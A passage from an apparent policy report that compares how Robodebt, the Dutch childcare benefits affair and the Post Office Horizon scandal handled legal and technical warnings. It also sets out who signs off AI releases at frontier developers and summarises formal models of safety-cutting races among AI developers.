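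In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the method of calculating debts was legally problematic. Nobody asked the firm to finalise it. Anne Pulford, a principal lawyer at the department, told the Royal Commission that officials treat an unfinished draft as if they had never received it, and that she had seen this many times. Holmes replied, "I'm appalled," SBS reported. Campbell, who had moved from Human Services in 2017 to become secretary of Social Services, said that she did not learn of the advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly.

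The draft kept p low for the people at the top and d low for the people below them. This required only that somebody omit a routine step, not that anyone lie. Holmes recommended that departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they had not. Under her proposal, departments could still ignore the advice, but somebody would have to sign the decision to do so.

A court could have settled the question early in 2019, when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt. In March a government solicitor advised that her case did not appear hopeless, which Holmes called a roundabout way of saying that it had prospects of success. Human Services dropped the debt, which prevented a hearing that would have tested averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). By giving up one person's debt, the department protected all the others, and the scheme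 continued for months.

### What ministers said in public

Holmes found that Tudge knew by January 2017 that the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices. He made improvements but would not consider any significant change to its fundamental features. On 10 January his office told him that a long-serving welfare employee had described the errors to a journalist. He dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes, and it did not address incorrect debts. That was too little time to investigate the allegation, so the reply can only have been a defence. Christian Porter, then Minister for Social Services, never had his department produce its legal advice. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’: Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout* reports that Holmes thought the scheme would probably have ended if Porter had done so promptly in early 2017.

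Holmes found that Stuart Robert, who took over the portfolio for the second time in May 2019, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts, despite his own doubts, with "statistics which he knew could not be right". Robert cited the convention that cabinet ministers support government policy in public whatever they think of it. Holmes replied that nothing compels a minister to make a statement he knows is false. The convention lets a minister keep quiet about disagreeing with a policy, but it does not cover factual claims such as an error rate.

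The ministers all rejected the criticism or described their conduct more favourably. Tudge denied any wrongdoing. Robert told journalists that he was the minister who "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme, the Goulburn Post reported. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services, testified that Robert had at first dismissed her calls to end it. Both accounts can be true, since Robert announced the end of averaging within two months of the Solicitor-General's advice. Leon also had a reputation to protect, because Holmes found that she had handled parts of the Masterton case so as to avoid scrutiny. In 2023, Morrison rejected every adverse finding. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the anti-corruption report cleared him of misleading cabinet.

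### The Palmen memorandum

In the Netherlands, a March 2017 memo by Sandra Palmen, the authority's own lawyer, called for compensating the parents but got no further than senior civil servants. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation in a public report on the case that August, but parliament did not learn of Palmen's earlier advice until the autumn of 2020. The delay mattered because an agency can dispute an ombudsman's opinion much more easily than its own lawyer's.

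Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, spent those years questioning the state secretaries in charge. The parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 judged many of the answers late, incomplete or wrong. A state secretary who had never seen the memo could give a wrong answer in good faith, and several ministers told the committee that the warnings had not reached them. Mark Rutte's governments also generally refused to show parliament papers recording officials' personal views on policy. This is a reasonable way to encourage frank advice, since civil servants may write more openly if they know the opposition will not read it. But in this affair frank advice did not help the parents, and the secrecy kept it from the members of parliament who were pressing for answers.

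Menno Snel, the state secretary, resigned in December 2019, shortly after parents received copies of their own files with many pages blacked out. The whole government resigned on 15 January 2021 and promised to publish more of the advice behind its decisions. Cabinet minutes released that April showed that ministers had complained in 2019 about members of their own coalition who kept asking questions.

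### What it cost them

The Dutch resignation came two months before an already scheduled election. Eric Wiebes, who had been state secretary when Palmen wrote her memo, left the government at once, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party came first in the election, and he remained prime minister until July 2024. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In December 2024, Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

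In Australia, Campbell became head of the foreign affairs department in 2021, after the government had already agreed to settle the class action over Robodebt. She resigned from the public service in July 2023, after Holmes's report. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not demote or fine those who had left. Holmes had foreseen this problem and recommended a formal declaration of misconduct that would also apply to former employees.

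She had also put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing any trial. The anti-corruption body decided in April 2024 to take no action on the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that its own commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new team started work a year later. After 35 days of private hearings, the body reported in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and another official, Catherine Halbert, had not. Withnell and Wilson had both retired, and the body referred neither to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. An inquiry that can compel people to answer is more likely to find out what they did, but it may have to give up punishing them, so a higher d comes with a lower L.

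The government released the sealed chapter the next day, and the attorney-general told parliament that every investigation had finished. The scheme had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### Voters against shareholders

Ministers arguably still had more to fear than any company executive. The Royal Commission publicly questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours about documents that a private firm would never have to show. Albanese called the commission a key election commitment. This suggests a pressure that markets lack, since a party that wins office has both the power and a strong motive to open its opponents' files. The Dutch affair brought down a government, whereas company boards do not resign together because a product has harmed members of the public.

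Elections are slow to punish, though, and they punish parties rather than individual ministers. The Australian government won the May 2019 election after more than two years of heavy public criticism of Robodebt. It lost in 2022, when voters had many other concerns. A minister making decisions in 2017 could reasonably expect to have left the post before anyone examined the records, and most had.

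Executives can suffer badly when the victims are their own shareholders. Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), followed 2,206 people whom American regulators held responsible for false company accounts. About 93 per cent lost their jobs and 28 per cent faced criminal charges. The officials and ministers behind Robodebt faced nothing comparable. However, the study covers only people whom regulators had already caught, and their offence was deceiving investors, who can sack a manager. Welfare claimants could not sack Tudge, and people harmed by the misuse of an AI model cannot sack the head of the company that built it. When outsiders are harmed, the public system seems better at establishing what happened, but neither system does much to deter the person making the decision.

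### Who signs at an AI company

Frontier AI developers have written down who decides on a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision jointly. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Before going ahead, the two had to send their decision, the test report and any internal or external feedback to the board and to a trust that appoints some of the directors.

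On paper, requiring the chief executive to receive the test results is much stricter than anything around Robodebt, where investigators could not establish for certain who had stopped a consultant's report. An executive under that requirement can hardly claim that nobody told him. But Australia's Cabinet Handbook also made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they brought to cabinet, and Morrison still escaped personal fault because he had relied on his experts. An AI executive can make the same defence, perhaps more fairly when the warning concerns a risk rather than a law. The claim that a safety team judged the risk acceptable is also harder to disprove than the claim that the executive never saw the memo.

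How well a signed file prevents deniability depends on what it contains and who can read it. A signature on a two-page summary proves little about what the signer knew, as the Expenditure Review Committee showed. If the file also includes staff objections and the signer's reasons for overruling them, the signer will find it much harder to claim ignorance. Anthropic's requirement to pass on feedback partly achieves this, but it guarantees only that directors and trustees see the feedback, and they have their own reasons to protect the company. The public usually sees only the company's own account of its tests. Outsiders generally need a court, a regulator or a leak to get the internal file, and companies can rewrite the frameworks that require them to keep one.

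## The Post Office and Fujitsu: public ownership with commercial targets

The Post Office's internal files, which became public only through a court case and then a public inquiry, show a company under both political and commercial pressure. The British government, which owns the Post Office, subsidised it because many small branches could not support themselves, but wanted to reduce the subsidy. The yearly payment fell from £210 million in 2012–13 to £50 million in 2020–21.

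Paula Vennells was chief executive of the Post Office from 2012 to 2019. Testifying to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), she agreed that the government had provided a £1.6 billion package, partly to keep branches open and partly to fund investment meant to save money. She also recalled a very difficult meeting in about 2013, at which a minister told the company to convert 50 branches a week, rather than 19, to a new operating model. She accepted that the company had become commercially viable by about 2017, and was sure that this turnaround was part of the reason she later received a CBE, a royal honour.

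Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has not yet published his detailed findings on who was responsible for the scandal. His first volume covered the victims' suffering and their compensation. It blamed "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions, but left the evidence for this to later volumes (TechMarketView, 2025). Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that the five remaining volumes would appear together and that he was "still some months away" from finishing. Until then, the best evidence on most of the decisions comes from documents, testimony and two High Court judgments of 2019.

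### Who gained from a shortfall

Suppose a bug makes Horizon record £2,000 of takings that a branch never received. The till then holds £2,000 less than Horizon shows. If the postmaster makes up the difference, the Post Office receives £2,000 that it never lost. The standard contract made postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as a debt without showing that any of these had caused it. Gary Thomas, a former Post Office investigator, told the inquiry in 2023 that his team had bonus objectives tied to the money it recovered.

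These recoveries, the gain from going on (V), were modest for a company of that size. The cost of stopping (S) was much larger. If the Post Office had admitted that the software was unreliable, it would have had to refund postmasters, reopen convictions and repair or replace the accounts system in more than 11,000 branches. The government would have had to cover whatever the company could not afford, just as it was trying to reduce the subsidy. Fujitsu would have had to make repairs and possibly pay damages. S also grew with every shortfall the Post Office collected.

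### Fujitsu's choice between repair and maintenance

Horizon came from ICL, a British computer firm that Fujitsu owned. It began as a private finance project, in which the supplier pays for development and earns the money back once the system is in use, so delays cost the supplier money. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsus roots in government go too deep* describes a system with many technical problems before the roll-out, and a government that gave in to pressure to go ahead.

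In 1998 an internal task force criticised the quality of the code that recorded transactions at the counter. The company's auditors later asked what had happened to the idea of rewriting it. In May 2000, according to documents that the inquiry examined, managers closed the question because they had chosen to keep paying for maintenance rather than pay for a rewrite. This may be the clearest example in the affair of anyone comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of going on. A rewrite during the roll-out would have taken Fujitsu time and money, and maintenance would cost it money too, but the managers' comparison left out what postmasters would pay whenever a bug got through.

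Fujitsu later had a further reason to defend the system, because its contract included supplying the Post Office with Horizon data and witness statements for prosecutions. An employee who told a court that the data might be wrong would have undermined a service his employer sold. Williams found in his first volume that Post Office officials should have known of the bugs too. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports his conclusion that managers at both organisations had kept up the fiction that the data was accurate.

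A supplier normally has to worry that a dissatisfied customer will leave, but the Post Office has struggled to replace Fujitsu. It wanted to end the contract as early as 2013, according to Computer Weekly, but abandoned an attempt to have IBM build a replacement system. It has since had to extend Fujitsu's contract because another replacement is late, and a one-year extension in December 2024 was worth £40 million. Fujitsu has also kept other public work since the scandal was exposed. Computer Weekly counted £450 million of government contracts in a recent 12-month period, even though the company promised in January 2024 to pause bidding for new ones.

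The Post Office's misconduct may protect Fujitsu. Litigation lawyers consulted for Tax Policy Associates' *Do Post Office failures stop it from suing Fujitsu?* (2024) saw little prospect of the Post Office recovering the cost of the scandal in court, because its own failures had contributed so much. If they are right, Fujitsu's legal position became safer each year that the Post Office vouched for Horizon.

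### Second Sight and the £50 million

In 2012, after members of parliament took up postmasters' complaints, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. The firm's interim report of July 2013 found no system-wide problem so far, but described two bugs that had affected 76 branches. Vennells learned of a third bug the same month. She testified that senior IT managers had told her for years that Horizon had no bugs that could affect branch accounts.

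The company set up a mediation scheme, and about 150 postmasters applied. By February 2014, according to an inquiry document reported by the BBC, Vennells thought Second Sight's estimates of what the claims might cost, up to £50 million, were far above what the company had in mind. She denied at the inquiry that the Post Office had been unwilling to pay. In March 2015 the company closed the scheme's independent working group and gave Second Sight notice, shortly before the accountants were due to finish their final report.

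A £50 million settlement, roughly £330,000 for each applicant, would have been a large expense for a company partly funded by subsidy. A generous settlement would also have given every other postmaster who had made up a shortfall a reason to claim. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 people had received redress by the end of September 2026. The total paid is about 35 times the £50 million that Vennells found too high. Managers in 2014 could not have known that figure, but they could have seen that claims might not stop at 150 people.

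### Simon Clarke's advice

Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that prosecuted postmasters for the Post Office. On 15 July 2013 he advised that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported the prosecutions, had known of bugs and failed to tell the courts about them. Clarke wrote that the Post Office could not use Jenkins as a witness again, that it was in breach of its duties as a prosecutor, and that it had to consider what to tell people already convicted.

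The Post Office acted on the less expensive part of this advice. It largely gave up prosecutions that relied on Horizon, and lost little by doing so except a deterrent. Cartwright King reviewed past cases and disclosed the Second Sight report in some of them. But the company did not give Clarke's advice to convicted postmasters until November 2020, seven years late, and the following April the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Disclosure in 2013 would have invited appeals, and then compensation claims from people who had gone to prison.

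Vennells told the inquiry that she had thought the bugs were few and had been fixed, and that nobody had explained to her that the company had breached its duties. This may be true, since she relied on her lawyers' summaries. But she agreed that by mid-2013 she knew that the expert had left out two bugs and could not appear again, that people were asking about remote access to branch accounts, and that attempts to reopen convictions posed a reputational and possibly a financial risk. When Sam Stein, a barrister for postmasters, asked whether these facts called for a deep investigation, she replied, "I absolutely wish we had done that."

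### The Royal Mail prospectus

The government was preparing that summer to sell shares in Royal Mail, which had been the Post Office's parent company until April 2012. A company that offers shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks, and its directors are legally responsible for the contents. An AI developer that goes public has a similar duty. Horizon was relevant to the prospectus because of Royal Mail's relationship with the Post Office. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Extracts of the Prospectus for POL* shows that Royal Mail earned about £1.7 billion in the year to March 2013 from stamps and other products sold at post offices, and that the draft prospectus listed the relationship among the material risks.

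An email in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Prospectus* (2025) shows that by 21 August the Post Office had obtained a change to a passage in Royal Mail's prospectus that mentioned "issues with the horizon system". On Friday 20 September, Vennells's chief of staff, Martin Edwards (2013), told her in *Prospectus update* that one paragraph on the subject remained and that Royal Mail would file the document by eight o'clock on Monday morning. Investors would have read in that paragraph that an interim report into alleged problems with Horizon had found nothing system-wide, but had suggested that the company examine its training and support for postmasters.

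That evening Vennells (2013), in emails headed *Prospectus*, asked Jon Millidge, Royal Mail's company secretary, to remove the paragraph. She argued that the issue was not a risk to Royal Mail and that the paragraph was misleading in a section on IT risks, since the findings concerned training and support. She added that it could open up "a sensitive and politically high profile situation". Millidge wondered about moving it to the section on contracts, but she refused. On Saturday he wrote that Royal Mail should be able to remove it, but he had to confirm on Monday. On Sunday she told her chair, Alice Perkins, "I have earned my keep on this one."

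The emails stop before Monday, so they show only the request and a provisional yes. Vennells later admitted, at the inquiry on 24 May 2024, that she had got the reference removed, Newsio (2024) reported. The government sold 60 per cent of Royal Mail in October 2013 for £1.98 billion.

Her objection had some basis. The paragraph said that Horizon had no system-wide fault, and the Post Office would bear most of the cost if it turned out to have one. But Royal Mail was more involved than she suggested, because its lawyers had handled the prosecutions until the two companies separated. The paragraph was also far milder than the facts she knew. An accurate version would have mentioned three bugs, an expert witness the Post Office could no longer use, and convictions that might come back to court.

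People often expect investors to be told the truth even when the public isn't, because directors can be sued for a misleading prospectus. Here the duty to investors did put a sentence about Horizon into a draft, at a time when convicted postmasters had not seen Clarke's advice. But Royal Mail's directors depended on the Post Office for information about the Post Office, and nothing in these emails suggests that they knew what Clarke had written. The people who did know had no duty to Royal Mail's investors, so the threat of liability didn't apply to them.

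### The Swift review and the Bates litigation

Tim Parker became chairman in October 2015, and a minister asked him to take a fresh look at the complaints. He commissioned a review from Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister who had been the government's leading outside counsel. Swift reported in February 2016 and drew attention to earlier work by the accountants Deloitte, which indicated that some Fujitsu staff could alter branch data, contrary to what the Post Office had told the public. He recommended investigating this further and getting legal advice on whether the Post Office had brought theft charges without enough evidence in order to get guilty pleas to false accounting.

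In April 2016 Alan Bates and other postmasters started a group claim. The Post Office's lawyers then advised Parker to end the follow-up work as a chairman's review and continue any of it within the defence of the claim, where legal privilege would let the company withhold communications with its lawyers from the claimants. Parker agreed. He had also kept the full report from his own board, on legal advice. Continuing the review openly would have cost very little in fees, but it might have produced evidence for the claimants. The lawsuit therefore gave the company a reason to stop looking, even though it also raised the chance of exposure.

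The Post Office could still have settled, but it decided to fight. Its lawyers told the High Court that a win for the postmasters on the contract would be an "existential threat" to the way it ran its business. The ruling would indeed affect its dealings with every branch. When the judge decided most of the contract questions against the company in March 2019, it asked him to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal turned down its application to appeal.

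In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The sum was close to the £50 million of 2014, but it was shared among 555 people, and the Post Office also had to pay its own lawyers. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office spent £308 million on law firms over 11 years, though much of that went on the later compensation schemes and the inquiry rather than the Bates litigation. Days after the settlement, the judge ruled that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable.

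### Ownership at arm's length

Ministers had an answer ready when postmasters appealed to them as the owners. In May 2010 Ed Davey, the minister for postal affairs, declined to meet Bates. He wrote that the government kept an arm's-length relationship with the company so that it had commercial freedom, and that Horizon's integrity was an operational matter for its managers. (He did meet Bates that October.)

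There are good reasons for such an arrangement. A minister who could direct a state-owned company's daily business might keep branches open in marginal constituencies, and ministers should not choose whom to prosecute. But an owner can leave management alone and still ask whether an accounting system works. Sir Stephen Lovegrove headed the Shareholder Executive, the civil service unit that looked after the government's holdings in companies. In his *Witness Statement*, he tentatively named corporate governance as an important contributor to what went wrong.

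The distance also varied with the subject. The minister who wanted 50 conversions a week was intervening in operations, and so were the officials who pressed Royal Mail over its prospectus. On 20 September 2013 Will Gibson of the Shareholder Executive wrote to his colleague Tim McInnes, in *RM prospectus* (2013), that they had made their concerns clear to Royal Mail, "on the Horizon point in particular". He complained that Royal Mail was being slippery because its own directors were responsible for the document, but thought that it appreciated "the need to avoid political problems". Officials therefore treated the description of Horizon as a matter for them, while ministers treated its reliability as a matter for the company, which gave ministers deniability for many years.

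The consequences for individuals are still uncertain. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution by late 2026. They had earlier said they would need a much larger team to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, more than 14 years after Clarke wrote his advice.

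Commercial targets did not make the Post Office quicker to act on warnings. They might have if the people losing money had been customers who could go elsewhere, but postmasters had put their savings into their branches and could not easily leave. Public ownership did not help either, because the government wanted a smaller subsidy and a flotation without controversy. The effects of the two pressures cannot be separated in this case, since the company was under both throughout. A government department with no targets might have fought the postmasters just as hard, and a private company with strong competitors might have replaced Horizon in 2001. The Post Office was also unusual in prosecuting the people who ran its branches, which made every later admission cost more than a refund. An AI developer getting its first warning about a new model has rivals but no such history to defend.

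## Market competition and the race among AI developers

An AI developer that releases a stronger model first may win customers who later find switching inconvenient, and it can use the model to speed up its own research. Researchers have formally modeled the resulting race pressure since at least 2013. In these formal models, two firms can end up taking risks that neither wanted. Adding a third firm increases the risk in some models but not in others.

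### A model in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, so precautions hold a team back. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't change these odds.

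Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and because a win is worth 1, its expected payoff rises by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until s = 0.5, where a win is worth only 0.5 and the gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss. Disaster now happens half the time. Each team still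 wins half the races, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25.

With n teams, the gain from a small cut in safety (s) is proportional to se/μ and the loss to 1/n. Setting them equal gives s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety. Adding teams increases the risk of disaster because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking the risk. Greater enmity (e) also increases it. A large μ reduces it because natural differences in capability then outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

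If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions, but they win only when every other team is weaker still. With K = en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − μn/[(n + 1)K] if μ is below K, and Kⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

If all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.6, and e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3. At any higher level, the rival would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.05. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e. For a larger μ, the formula adds the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n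 + 1)μⁿ].

These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the three authors. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that skimped on safety. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

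These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and precautions that always slow a team down. Real developers release several AI models a year, and the company in second place still has customers. But developers do publish test scores when they release a model, which puts them closer to the last column of the table than to the fourth. In that case, a narrow lead makes the race dangerous.

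*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides limited experimental evidence that position in a race affects safety choices. In its short, simplified race, being behind was associated with unsafe choices. However, this pattern came from exploratory analysis rather than a preregistered prediction, and the players risked losses only for themselves.

### More firms, or an earlier launch

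In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or beat people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

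When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an example with invented figures, each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening whether or not any particular firm takes part. A firm that stays out expects to lose 40. A firm that joins four equal rivals has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 30 if there is no catastrophe, which adds 0.6 × 30/5 = 3.6, so it expects to lose 36.4 and is better off joining. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, told the school (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different way and calls these conditions the "suicide region". The argument depends heavily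 on the firm's belief that its own withdrawal would hardly reduce the danger. If leaving the race lowered the risk from 40 to 35 per cent, the firm would do better to leave.

The critical number also matters for policy on computing power. Extra resources always speed up AGI in the Chicago model, but when there are only a few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can increase both its speed and its safety. Restricting resources in a small market could therefore make AGI less safe.

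A year earlier, one of the same three authors had published a model (Polborn 2025) in which danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players in that model settle on the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Because two reasonable models lead to opposite conclusions, a model alone is not enough to support advice to merge the AI companies or break them up.

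*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), is about whether to launch a product now or test it first, a decision closer to the ones compared in this report. Suppose two firms each have a new product with an independent 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. The whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe launch would cost a firm serving the whole market 2.5. A test takes one period and always finds the flaw. A firm that launches alone without testing expects a payoff of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05 in the first period, so a monopolist would test.

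If the early firm also has an advantage, it keeps 70 per cent of the market in the second period even when its rival enters then, compared with 50 per cent if both had waited. The extra 20 percentage points matter only when both products are safe, which has a probability of 0.49, so they are worth 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098. That exceeds the expected loss of 0.05, so the firm launches without testing, and its rival does the same. Each firm then expects 0.43 over the two periods, compared with 0.455 if both had tested.

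If the early firm kept only 58 per cent, its advantage would be worth about 0.039, and it would no longer launch first. But if it expected its rival to launch, it would launch too, because the two firms would split the first-period loss and each bear only 0.025. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would be content to wait, but a rumour that the other plans to launch is enough to make them launch.

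The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which competition produces too few early launches for the firms' own good. If two products probably share the same flaws and laboratory tests are poor, each firm may hold back so that the other tries its product on the public first. The analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is reasonable for a model that customers reach through the company's servers, but not for one that anybody can download.

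### When customers reward safety

The race models treat precautions only as a competitive disadvantage, which is often wrong. A business that pays for an AI agent to handle its accounts will notice if the agent deletes them, and may switch to a more careful supplier. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share in their model can also represent a premium for a product that experience has shown to be safe.

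A small change to the 2013 model cuts the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero in the example with two uninformed teams. The change is to assume that customers value reliability enough to restore half of what a team's score loses to precautions. A 0.01 cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by only 0.005. At full safety, that gain exactly equals the loss from the added risk of disaster, so neither team cuts safety.

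Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, has argued that companies already have the responsibility and the incentive to make their systems safe, according to Outlook India's *‘Right To Be Afraid’: Sam Altman Urges Trust In AI Firms*. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said at the Dreamforce conference in September 2026 that a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it, and that no new laws were needed.

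Their argument works for harm that falls on paying customers soon enough for them to recognise it, but much less well for harm to other people. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the customer is the criminal, who is satisfied with the product. Customers may even prefer the less careful product, because safeguards also refuse some legitimate requests. And when the feared harm is a rare catastrophe, a careless company can have an excellent record until it happens.

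### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a comparable clause, which required OpenAI to announce any such change, among other conditions. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

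This resembles the case in the 2013 model where everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a pause that rivals ignore might put less careful companies in front. But the company has promised to pause only when it is comfortably ahead, and so has little to lose by pausing, and it judges the size of its own lead. The change may also have reduced Anthropic's influence over its competitors. In the Chicago model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, but they have less reason to do so if the commitment lapses when they catch up.

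On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow down together. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and eventually cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, but the slowdown depended on other developers taking part. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. A few days later Altman criticised companies that say they will slow down or act responsibly only if others do, according to the Financial Express article *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’*. He did not name any company, but OpenAI's own framework had contained such a condition.

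In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he also wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared safety requirements backed by auditors, governments or international bodies.

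On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist made a more specific proposal, under which developers would agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published scores for its own models for the first time, on a logarithmic version of the scale. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

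Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out two difficulties with the measure. OpenAI computed its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code, so another company's scores on other data would not be comparable. Training after the text-prediction stage can also make a model more capable without changing the score from that stage. Pachocki recommended combining several measures for this reason. The 2013 model also suggests that publishing scores could increase the pressure if companies then fail to agree on a limit, because the scores show them how close the race is. But it is hard to see how they could agree on a limit without measuring where each of them stands.

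### How much a common limit might achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race among three developers with a common rule that binds them all. Its model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

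Gan assumed the first pair of numbers, taking them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until the developers in the model chose to race that fast. The model produces the second pair, which depends on those assumptions and on others about how quickly safety research yields results. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and his comparisons between policies are more useful than any single figure.

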